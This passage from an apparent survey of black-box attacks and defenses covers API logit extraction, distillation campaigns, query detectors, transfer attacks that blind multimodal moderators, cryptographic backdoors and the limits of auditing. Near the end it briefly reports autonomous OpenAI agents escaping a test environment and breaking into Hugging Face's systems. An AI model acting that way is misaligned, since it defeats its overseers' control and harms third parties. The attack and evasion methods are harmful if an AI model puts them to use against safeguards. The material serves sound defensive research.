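| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

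OpenAI confirmed all five widths. To protect the weights, the researchers didn't recover W for the last three models. They see no immediate practical use for this layer alone and no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, which are nonlinear.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo had a width of about 4,096. OpenAI had asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish their own figure.

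Finlayson and colleagues also had to account for randomness in OpenAI's API, which sometimes returned slightly different scores for the same prompt, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. An attacker can tell which version of the scores an answer came from by leaving the two most likely tokens unbiased and checking the gap between their logprobs. With four versions, getting a full set of scores takes about 133,000 queries instead of 25,000.

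They argue that providers might still want to return scores. Each model's scores occupy a different part of the space of possible scores, so customers could use them to check for unannounced model replacements or updates.

### More restricted outputs

Carlini and colleagues also considered an API that returns only the most likely token's logprob and allows only biases of 0 and −1. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 50% and the attacker wants to find the probability of another token, which is 10%. A bias of −1 divides the second token's weight by e, reducing it from 0.10 to 0.037. The weights now add up to 0.937, so the top token's probability rises to 0.50/0.937, or 53.4%. The attacker can calculate the 10% from this rise. The method is imprecise for very rare tokens because the rise is tiny.

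If the API returns no logprobs at all, the attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token. The bias at which this happens equals the gap between its logit and the top one, and a binary search finds it, much as HopSkipJump finds a classifier's decision boundary. The best version tests many tokens at once:

| What the API returns | Precision of each logit | Queries per logit |
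|---|---|---|
| Five logprobs | 23.0 bits | 0.25 |
| One logprob, with biases of 0 or −1 | 6.1 bits | 1.0 |
| No logprobs, simple binary search | 7.2 bits | 10.0 |
| No logprobs, best method | 18.0 bits | 3.7 |

Hiding the logprobs makes the attacker send about 15 times as many queries but doesn't prevent the attack, much like hiding a classifier's scores. Removing the logit bias would stop all of these attacks, but customers would lose a useful control. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refusing requests that use both logit bias and logprobs. An operator could also limit the number of biased queries per prompt, but stopping an attacker with many accounts would require a shared query store, which has the privacy problem described for Blacklight.

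Another option is to disguise the model's width by adding extra columns to W and feeding them random noise. If the weights in those columns are small enough, the noise barely affects the model's predictions. This method made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already stopped returning logprobs for prompt tokens. Those logprobs would have given an attacker many sets of scores from each query.

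Some APIs still return scores. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tests what someone could learn from the top 20 scores, which it uses as an example of what a standard API exposes. Even these allowed better-than-chance guesses about details of the input that the model hadn't been asked about.

### PRADA and dummy queries

Restricting scores does little against someone who collects ordinary answers and trains another model on them. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) tried to detect this from the queries sent to image classifiers. For each new query, PRADA measures the distance to the closest earlier query from the same customer that got the same label. An honest customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve. The extraction attacks of the time made new images by changing existing ones by a fixed amount, so many of their distances were nearly identical. PRADA uses the Shapiro–Wilk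 test to check how well the distances fit a bell curve, and flags the customer if the fit is too poor. It detected every earlier extraction attack without a false positive.

An attacker who knows about the test can hide the pattern with dummy queries. Suppose the attacker's ordinary photographs are about 10 apart and each altered one is at a distance of 1 from an earlier picture. The attacker sends extra pictures at distances that fill the gap, until all the distances together look like one broad bell curve, and ignores the answers to them. If this takes two dummies for every useful query, the attack needs three times as many queries to get the same information.

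Some attacks, such as KnockoffNets, don't need dummy queries. KnockoffNets copies a classifier by sending it ordinary photographs of other things, such as CIFAR-100 pictures for a CIFAR-10 classifier. *D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA couldn't reliably tell these queries from legitimate ones, because the distances between natural photographs already look normally distributed.

### Copying by distillation

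Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but most forbid competitors from distilling their models. OpenAI has complained about unauthorized distillation since early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three Chinese AI companies, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of those exchanges.

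In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described much larger campaigns:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | more than 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
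| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

Some of this traffic was very light per account. Xiaomi's averaged about 13 requests per account per day. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in the ten-day period, or about six per account per day. A rate limit strict enough to stop either would also stop most paying customers. Alibaba's accounts were busier, averaging about 850 exchanges each on the peak day.

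### Why similarity detection carries over poorly

Stateful detectors rely on an attacker having to send many queries close to one input when searching for an adversarial example. A company copying a model wants varied queries instead, because a thousand nearly identical questions teach the new model little more than one. Good training data also resembles what real users ask.

In several of these campaigns, the queries came from real users. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. Xiaomi replayed its customers' conversations through Claude. SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers that had logged other people's exchanges, so it got part of its training data without sending any queries itself. Measuring the distance between prompts would not distinguish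 these requests from ordinary use.

Similarity between prompts can still help detect distillation when the distiller writes the prompts. Anthropic saw variations of the same prompt arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, although each one looked harmless. But a detector like Blacklight would also match requests from legitimate software, such as a customer-service program that puts the same page of instructions before every question.

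Anthropic therefore relied heavily on information about the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also recommend that providers look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

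These signals led to bans, but new accounts kept appearing. Just Security writes that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to a second pool. OpenAI now bans whole networks at once, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. Distillers can evidently still replace banned accounts cheaply.

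### Hiding the reasoning

Providers also try to make the answers less useful for training. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and distillers particularly want this text. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许) reports an experiment by Anthropic in which a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Training on summaries therefore still produced a model that programs well. The article doesn't give the model's score before distillation, which is needed to tell how much of the improvement the summaries prevented.

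By late 2026, Claude's API returned the model's reasoning only in encrypted form. Customers send the encrypted blocks back with their next message so that Claude can continue from them. Some had found they could make Claude print the hidden text by editing the earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that the conversation before each block is unchanged. The check applies to all API accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31 for several slightly older models. On some models, a block works only for the account that created it or a linked account, so someone trying to distill the model can't simply move saved conversations to a new account after a ban.

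OpenAI's API shows customers summaries of the model's hidden reasoning and discards the reasoning itself if someone edits an earlier message. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that attacks in OpenAI's internal test extracted protected reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% from GPT-6.2 Astra. However, OpenAI designed both the defense and the test, and many of the detectors in earlier sections also did very well at first but worse once someone else attacked them.

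In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimates from real traffic that its new measures cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 percent. The company can count only the harvesting it recognises, so the estimate would be too high if distillers learned to avoid its detectors.

These measures also burden honest customers. Programs that shorten or rewrite earlier messages to save space may need changes. Anthropic also runs a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, with a false positive rate below 0.1%, and has charged for blocked requests since September 24. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers, but customers also pay for requests blocked by mistake. O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all, because customers pay for it and often need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

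The security agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. This resembles the misleading scores that AAA returns, but it is worse for a customer suspected by mistake, because the answer itself may be wrong. The agencies add that distillers already try to detect such countermeasures by checking the quality of the answers they collect.

### What outsiders can check

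Providers don't publish the account records behind their accusations. OpenAI attributed part of a campaign that began in July to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers made the same complaint about claims that Moonshot had copied American models to build Kimi K3. Some pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

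The providers also have political reasons to publicize these campaigns. In its February report, Anthropic used them to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, suggested that making this case might explain the timing, according to TechInformed. The accusations could still be true, and Anthropic's reports include details, down to what particular customers were working on, that would be hard to explain if the company had seen no such traffic. But outsiders can't check how many of the exchanges were used for training or how much they improved the resulting models.

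The official advisory doesn't settle these questions. It states that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's report from the same month says the campaigns targeted its Opus models. The advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025.

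## Secret models, secret detectors and transfer attacks

All the defenses so far keep at least the model's weights secret, and often a detector's settings too. We can judge which secrets are safe to rely on by Kerckhoffs' principle, that only something small and replaceable should have to stay secret. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published it in 1883 as a rule for military ciphers, whose designs should cause no trouble if they fell into enemy hands. Users can change a cipher's key at will, but an army needs years to replace its cipher machines, and their design will probably leak because everyone who builds or repairs them knows it.

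### Keys, designs and weights

The random salts in Blacklight's hashes come closest to a key in this sense. A thief or a dishonest employee could copy them without the operator noticing, but the copies become useless once the operator clears the store and draws new salts. The Blacklight paper assumes this happens about once a day.

A detector's hidden design includes its method, its threshold and the number of queries it remembers. Former employees and published papers can reveal these details. An attacker can also learn how far apart queries must be to avoid detection just by observing which ones are refused. The operator may notice this probing if it checks its logs. It can change the threshold in minutes, but the attacker can measure the new one the same way, and only a few values avoid too many false alarms while still being useful.

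Weights can leak directly or through the model's answers. Eykholt and colleagues describe a case of each. A misconfigured server at the facial-recognition company Clearview AI exposed source code and credentials that an intruder could have used to download its models. The email security company Proofpoint attached its spam model's scores to the headers of scanned emails. Researchers sent many emails, trained their own model on the scores, and used it to design messages that got past the filter. Outsiders discovered both leaks. Once attackers have a copy, they can develop the attack on their own computer, where the operator can't see it. Replacing the weights means training a new model, which may make many of the same mistakes.

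### Attacking a substitute

Models trained for the same task make similar mistakes, so an attacker may not need the target model's weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker downloads or trains a substitute model, uses its gradients to compute an adversarial example, and sends the result to the target. Because the target receives only one query, a stateful detector has no earlier queries from the attack to compare it with. Adding noise to the scores or returning false ones doesn't help either, because the attacker doesn't use them.

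Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the practical form of this attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), where the attacker queries the target and trains the substitute on its answers. As with distillation, the queries can look like ordinary traffic, and Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring wouldn't stop an attacker who used such queries.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner's 2019 detector couldn't catch transfer attacks, so they combined it with ensemble adversarial training. The operator computes adversarial examples on several other networks with fixed weights, then trains its own network on those examples. The aim is to make the network resist input changes that fool networks in general.

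They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.05. The substitute was a deeper network trained on the same images. The first attack was FGSM, which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that increases the error. The second was a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which takes many smaller steps.

| Target network | Errors on unaltered images | FGSM, untargeted | Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | Carlini-Wagner, targeted |
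|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.8% | 73.8% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 14.6% | 14.4% | 16.4% | 1.0% |

The 14.4% is close to the trained network's error rate on unaltered images, so FGSM may have added almost no errors. But honest customers get nearly twice as many wrong labels. By a simple calculation, if one image in 10,000 is an FGSM attack, the training is worthwhile only if a successful attack does about 1,100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That could be true of a malware filter but probably not of a photo album.

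On the trained network, the best version of the Boundary Attack still succeeded on 95% of images, with an average of 391 detections, while the best version of NES succeeded on only 17%. On the ordinary network, the Boundary Attack succeeded on 100% of images, with an average of 288 detections.

The ordinary network's 73.8% also suggests that an operator would gain little by retraining after a leak. If the stolen network and its replacement were as alike as these two, most adversarial examples computed on the stolen network would still work on the replacement.

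### Substitutes with the same defense

Chen, Carlini and Wagner's substitute had no defense of its own, which probably made their results look too good. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine transfer attacks on 181 models, using both ordinary substitutes and substitutes built to resist adversarial examples. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table gives average error rates, with the strongest combination of attack and substitute in the last column:

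| Target models | No attack | Ordinary substitute | Defended substitute | Strongest combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% | 36.5% |

Defended models still do far better than ordinary ones, but attacks on them work best when crafted on a defended substitute. The strongest attack on defended CIFAR-10 models, VNI-FGSM, raised their error rate by 3.4 percentage points when crafted on an ordinary substitute and by 17.2 when crafted on a defended one. The substitute doesn't need to be especially robust, because its robustness had no clear relation to how well the attacks transferred. Public collections contain dozens of suitable models.

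*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers the explanation that robust models of the same family remain sensitive to the same parts of an image, so an attacker can use a substitute from that family to find where to make changes. If so, replacing a leaked robust model with a closely related one would help little.

### Transfer to commercial models in 2026

Recent transfer attacks target commercial language models that can describe pictures. The attacker usually starts with two pictures, say one of a street and one of a market, and changes the street picture slightly until public image encoders such as CLIP give both nearly the same embedding. If the attack transfers, the commercial model describes the altered street picture as a market.

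The attack in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes its change to a picture using three public CLIP encoders, without querying the target. Earlier attacks mostly matched only the encoder's final output. This one matches several late layers and randomly switches off parts of the encoders as it runs, so that the change doesn't depend on the quirks of one network. It takes about four minutes per picture on one graphics card. At ε = 16/255, it succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models. On six of them, halving ε to 8/255 reduced the average from 81.4% to 47.7%.

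*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, August 2026) tested a similar attack on five newer models. The attack's success rate ranged from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

"Success" is defined fairly loosely here. Nie and colleagues had a language model rate how similar the descriptions of the altered and target pictures were, and counted any score above 0.5 out of 1 as a success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results for a threshold of 0.9, at which its own attack succeeded only 3.3% to 15% of the time. The attacked models usually describe something like the target picture, but seldom the same scene in detail.

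That is enough to get a picture past a moderator. When Nie and colleagues asked models to identify unsafe pictures, the attack cut GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably protect it. In one test, high reasoning effort raised the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 from 64% to 70%.

An operator can try to remove the perturbation by processing each picture before passing it to the model. Jia and colleagues tested six such methods on six commercial models, with 100 pairs of pictures per model. Without processing, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time. JPEG compression reduced this to 80.3%, and a simple filter that replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbourhood reduced it to 60.5%. The best method, a trained network called DISCO, reduced it to 58.7%. An attacker who knew which method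 the operator used could include it in the offline computation, which might restore some of the attack's success rate.

### Adding a few queries

An attacker can also combine a substitute with queries, which Suya and colleagues call a hybrid attack. They divide most hybrid attacks into those that use the substitute to speed up a query attack and those that use the target's answers to improve the substitute. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) uses substitutes to find better starting points for an ordinary query attack.

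An attacker can also use a substitute's gradients to choose which directions to try, and even a poor substitute helps. If its gradient is nearly at right angles to the target's, with a cosine of 0.1, random probes would take about 5,400 queries to give an equally good estimate on a picture 299 pixels square, by the rough calculation used earlier for NES. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, used one ImageNet network's gradients to guide an untargeted attack on another. The attack succeeded on 99.9% of pictures, with a median of six queries.

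*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) assigns a weight to each model in a group of substitutes. The attacker computes a picture that fools the weighted group, sends it to the target, and adjusts the weights based on the target's output. With ten substitutes, the attacker searches over ten weights instead of 150,528 pixel values. Targeted attacks succeeded on over 90% of pictures with as few as three queries on average. Against Google Cloud Vision, an untargeted attack succeeded on 91% of pictures with an average of 2.9 queries.

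Attacks this short finish before the 2019 detector or Query Provenance Analysis begins checking. Blacklight can refuse the second query, but only if it matches that query to the first. If two pictures carry different perturbations of 13 brightness levels, with opposite signs at a fifth of the pixel values, they differ by about 5 levels on average. By the earlier estimate, that is too much for Blacklight to match them on CIFAR-10. AdvQDet would be harder to get past because it can match more heavily altered copies, but it can't catch the first query either, since there is no earlier query to compare it with.

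When the substitutes are already good, queries may add little. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) sent each commercial model 121 queries per picture, covering different parts of the picture to see which ones affected the model's description, then concentrated the perturbation on those parts. By a loose similarity threshold of 0.3, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-5, 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they sent the same queries to a public model instead, the rates were 93%, 81% and 64%. With 100 pairs of pictures per model, differences this small could be due to chance. An attacker could therefore lose very little by not sending the target the 121 queries, which a detector might well link because they show the same picture.

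### The value of a secret

Fenaux and colleagues calculated what an operator gains by hiding one fact, whether its model is defended. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the average error rates were:

| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary substitute | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended substitute | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the operator announces that its model is defended, the attacker chooses a defended substitute and causes an error rate of 36.4%. If the operator secretly uses an ordinary model 21.5% of the time, the attacker can't reliably match it, and the error rate is 36.1% with either substitute. Secrecy helped the operator in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could choose among all nine attacks, secrecy made no difference on CIFAR-10 and helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency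 can be at odds with security, but in these results an operator could announce its defense with almost no loss of security.

Hiding more than this can make an attack much harder. Eykholt and colleagues criticize an attack on a hospital's system for detecting improper access to patient records because the attack assumes that a doctor or nurse has the detector's weights. Medical staff would have no reason to have them, and an IT employee who had them could probably bypass the detector. The system also has no public interface, so an attacker can't simply send it test inputs and read the answers. Even on a public service, an attacker who doesn't know how many queries a detector remembers has to guess how many ordinary pictures to insert between attack queries, and inserting more to be safe gives the operator more time to respond.

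How much protection remains after a leak depends on the model underneath. Eykholt and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255, using Square Attack for an attacker without the weights and the white-box attack PGD for one who has them. The table gives accuracy:

| Network | No attack | Square Attack, weights secret | PGD, weights known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 42.7% | 2.3% |
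| Adversarially trained | 82.6% | 81.3% | 51.6% |

Square Attack was weaker here than in most other tests, so the table probably overstates how much secrecy helped. Still, once the weights leak, the ordinary network classifies almost none of the attacked images correctly, while the adversarially trained one gets half of them right.

A defense that relies on secrecy fails most suddenly when the model behind it is ordinary and the attacker can prepare everything offline. A detector doesn't help then, because the attacker sends only finished adversarial examples, and the operator may learn of the leak only from the damage. If many services use the same weights, one leak exposes them all. A leaked salt is far less serious, because the operator can replace it the same day without retraining.

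## What black-box-only evaluation can and cannot establish

People who test a model's robustness often can't see its weights, so they send it altered inputs and look at the answers. A successful query attack proves that the model has a weakness, but a failed one shows only that this attack, with these settings and this many queries, didn't find an adversarial example, and a better attack might quickly find one.

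### What a failed attack rules out

Suppose a tester picks 100 pictures at random, runs the same attack on each, and never succeeds. If the attack's true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That is 37% if p is 1%, but only 5% if p is 2.95%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. In general, the upper limit after n failures and no successes is close to 3/n:

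| Successes | Pictures | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14% |
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 4.7% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Small tests leave an attack's true success rate uncertain. Lee and colleagues' detector stopped two OARS attacks on all 20 images from each dataset, but the true success rate of each attack could still have been as high as 14%.

The calculation assumes independent attempts. If the tester instead runs the attack ten times on each of ten pictures, attempts on the same picture will tend to succeed or fail together. The conservative sample size is then ten, and the upper limit on the share of vulnerable pictures is 26%.

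The limit also applies only to pictures like those in the sample, and a real attacker can often choose which pictures to use. If an attack works on 3% of pictures, someone with 100 forbidden pictures has a 95% chance of getting at least one past the filter.

Above all, the limit applies only to the attack tested. The OARS versions of three attacks never succeeded against GWAD, but ordinary Square Attack nearly always did at ε = 0.05. Running the OARS attacks on more images would not have revealed this weakness.

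### Why random inputs miss what a search finds

Testing a model on random points within the perturbation budget doesn't depend on any particular attack. It estimates what fraction of the points around an image the model misclassifies, but it can miss rare errors, and an attacker needs to find only one misclassified point to succeed.

Suppose the margin is linear in d pixel values, and its gradient has the same magnitude c for each. Randomly raising or lowering every value by ε typically changes the margin by εc√d, because most of the effects cancel. Moving every value by ε in the harmful direction lowers the margin by εcd, which is √d times as much. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, √d is 388. If the margin is ten times the typical random change, random testing will practically never flip the label, yet the best attack can lower the margin by 39 times the amount needed to flip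 it.

Query attacks find such points by using the model's answers to guide the search. A failure is much harder to find when the answers give no clue to where it is. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a model that behaves normally except on certain trigger inputs. If one test input in 1,000 is a trigger, a tester needs 2,996 random queries for a 95% chance of seeing one. Triggers can also be much more common in use than in testing. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested in little snow and then delivered to a customer in a snowy region.

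Say that triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs but 20% of inputs in use, and that the model fails on all of them. After 1,000 tests, there is a 90% chance that the tester has seen no trigger, and the results look exactly like those of a safe model. The true failure rate could be 0% or 20%, and the tester has to give the same estimate in both cases. Whatever the estimate is, its average error over the two cases is at least 9 percentage points. (Srivastava's general formula guarantees only half of this, because the proof is looser than it needs to be.)

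Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't necessarily help a tester find triggers. Srivastava proves this for triggers that a random function scatters evenly over all inputs, so that every new query has the same small chance of hitting one. But such triggers would be just as rare in use, so they would do little harm. Triggers can be common in use and still impossible to find by searching only if someone knows a secret that the tester doesn't.

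### A backdoor that queries can't reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build a model with a hidden backdoor. In its example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a backdoor so that a slight change to any application gets it approved, then sells these changes to applicants.

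In a simple version, the company divides the input values into n groups, and the model checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values. If all n results match a secret pattern, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally. Here is an example with three groups:

| Group | Signs of the values | Non-negative values | Secret pattern | Change needed |
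|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +, − | odd | odd | none |
| 2 | +, + | even | odd | flip one sign |
| 3 | −, + | odd | even | flip one sign |

The company needs to change at most n values, plus one more to select the model's answer. An input that nobody has prepared matches the pattern with probability 1/2ⁿ, or about one in a trillion for n = 40. An input that matches 39 of the 40 groups gets an ordinary answer, so a query attack can't detect that it is getting closer to the pattern.

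Anyone who reads the weights could copy this secret pattern, so the full version uses a digital signature instead. The company keeps a secret key that makes signatures, and the model contains a public key that can only check them. The model treats most of the input as a message and a small part as its signature, and gives the company's answer only if the signature is valid. Changing 512 of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture by at most one brightness level each would be enough to store a 512-bit signature.

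Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor of this kind exists for every training method, and that no efficient tester can detect it through queries. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though most of modern cryptography depends on them. The result is limited to efficient testers because a tester with unlimited time could try every possible signature.

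The theorem is about a dishonest trainer. It doesn't show that queries will miss the adversarial examples that honest training leaves behind, and earlier sections describe many attacks that find them. Someone with the weights might also find the backdoor by noticing the signature check, although even they couldn't make a working input without the secret key. A second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues hides the backdoor from people with the weights as well, but it covers only certain simple networks with random features and relies on more specific assumptions, such as the hardness of certain lattice problems.

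A customer who doesn't trust a classifier's supplier can't establish its robustness through queries alone. Even if some training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest company could supply a version in which every input has an adversarial example, and the customer couldn't distinguish the two by querying them.

Srivastava proves a similar result for triggers created after the model is deployed. The proof also assumes that the tester can't compute the secret function, because otherwise the tester could use it to compute a trigger. The signature backdoor doesn't need this assumption, because being able to verify signatures doesn't help anyone forge them.

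A customer can try to disable a backdoor without finding it, for example by adding noise to many copies of each input and averaging the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. But heavy noise makes the model less accurate, and a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that survives it. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build a network that ordinary training leaves unchanged, so further training may not remove the backdoor either.

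### What query tests do well

A query test measures the whole deployed system, including any resizing, filters, detectors and rate limits, which a white-box test of the model alone leaves out. Eykholt and colleagues argue that testing models in isolation has led to a narrow range of defenses. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing AI security, lists 31 defenses against adversarial examples, all of which either filter inputs or change how the model handles them. None involves the rest of the system, such as account monitoring.

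Query tests can also reveal that a white-box test went wrong. An attacker with the weights can do anything an attacker without them can, so the best white-box attack must be at least as strong as the best query attack. If a query attack does better in a test, the white-box attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist, usually because the gradient was misleading.

Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. Almost any tiny change then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it fails. A query attack that changes pixels by 0.05 crosses the rounding thresholds and changes the scores. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists a query attack outperforming a white-box attack as one sign of this problem, and Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two in their guide to testing defenses. Testers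 who notice the problem can often repair the white-box attack, in this case by leaving out the rounding when they compute the gradient.

Defensive distillation is a clear case, since it stopped almost all gradient-based attacks but did little against the Boundary Attack.

This check can expose a weak white-box attack, but it can't prove that the attack is as strong as possible. On Eykholt and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the white-box attack reduced accuracy more than Square Attack did, as expected. That is reassuring, but a better white-box attack might reduce accuracy further.

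### Three claims about robustness

Papers on query defenses often move between three claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would refute it | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Few inputs have an adversarial example within ε | Successful attacks of any kind on many inputs | A proof that covers every change up to ε or, more weakly, the failure of strong white-box attacks |
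| Adversarial examples are expensive to find with queries | One cheap query attack | The failure of many different query attacks, each tuned against this defense |
| The tested attacks didn't find adversarial examples | A repeat of the test that does find them | The settings, budgets and number of successes |

The signature backdoor shows how much the claims in the first two rows can differ. Every input to the backdoored model has an adversarial example, but nobody without the key can find the planted ones by querying the model.

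Confusing the claims can also make a defense look worse than it is. For example, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured robustness as the distance to the nearest adversarial example their attack could find. Random noise adds almost no robustness by this measure, but it can still greatly increase the number of queries an attack needs.

More often, researchers treat the failure of a few attacks as evidence that all query attacks will need many queries. For example, random noise looked much more effective when Byun and colleagues tested it against attacks with default settings than when Qin and colleagues tested it against tuned attacks. *The Adaptive Arms Race* divides adapting an attack into two steps. The attacker first thinks of something that could get around the defense, such as rotating the picture between queries, and then finds the best settings for it. A program can find the settings,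 but people still have to come up with the idea.

By the paper's standard, a defense deserves trust only if researchers have tested it against an optimal attacker. That is the right ideal, but researchers can rarely prove that an attack is optimal. Without that proof, a claim that attacks need many queries applies only to the best attacks known so far and should include a date. For example, the number of queries that a label-only attack on ResNet-50 typically needs fell by a factor of more than 20 between 2019 and 2026.

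### How much access auditors need

The limits of query tests also matter to outside auditors, who check AI systems for safety problems or discrimination. Their access to leading models is often limited to queries and depends on the developer's consent, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

Outside evaluators sometimes get even less than black-box access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes one such case. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report.

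*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than queries. It points out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. An auditor who sees a refusal also can't tell whether it came from the model or from a filter in front of it. An auditor with the weights can compute gradients, examine the model's internal activity, or train it further to see whether harmful abilities reappear. To keep the weights secret, the developer could let auditors run these tests remotely or in a secure room on its premises.

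One of their examples is a language model that adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With queries alone, an auditor can only collect examples of this. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor could train a classifier to predict the user's politics from that activity. If no classifier could do so, the model would be very unlikely to adjust its answers to the user's politics. But this conclusion also depends on a failed search, because the auditor can try only some classifiers and a better one might succeed.

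Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least query access. The same training data or code can produce many different models, so examining the data or code doesn't establish how the finished system behaves, whereas a query tests the system itself. They agree with Casper and colleagues that some questions need more than queries. The two papers differ mainly in emphasis, since Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the whole development process.

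They also propose treating an audit as a statistical test in which the burden of proof is set by law. If a model is legally presumed safe, 100 tests without a failure leave that presumption in place, but a developer who has to show with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than 1% of inputs needs about 300.

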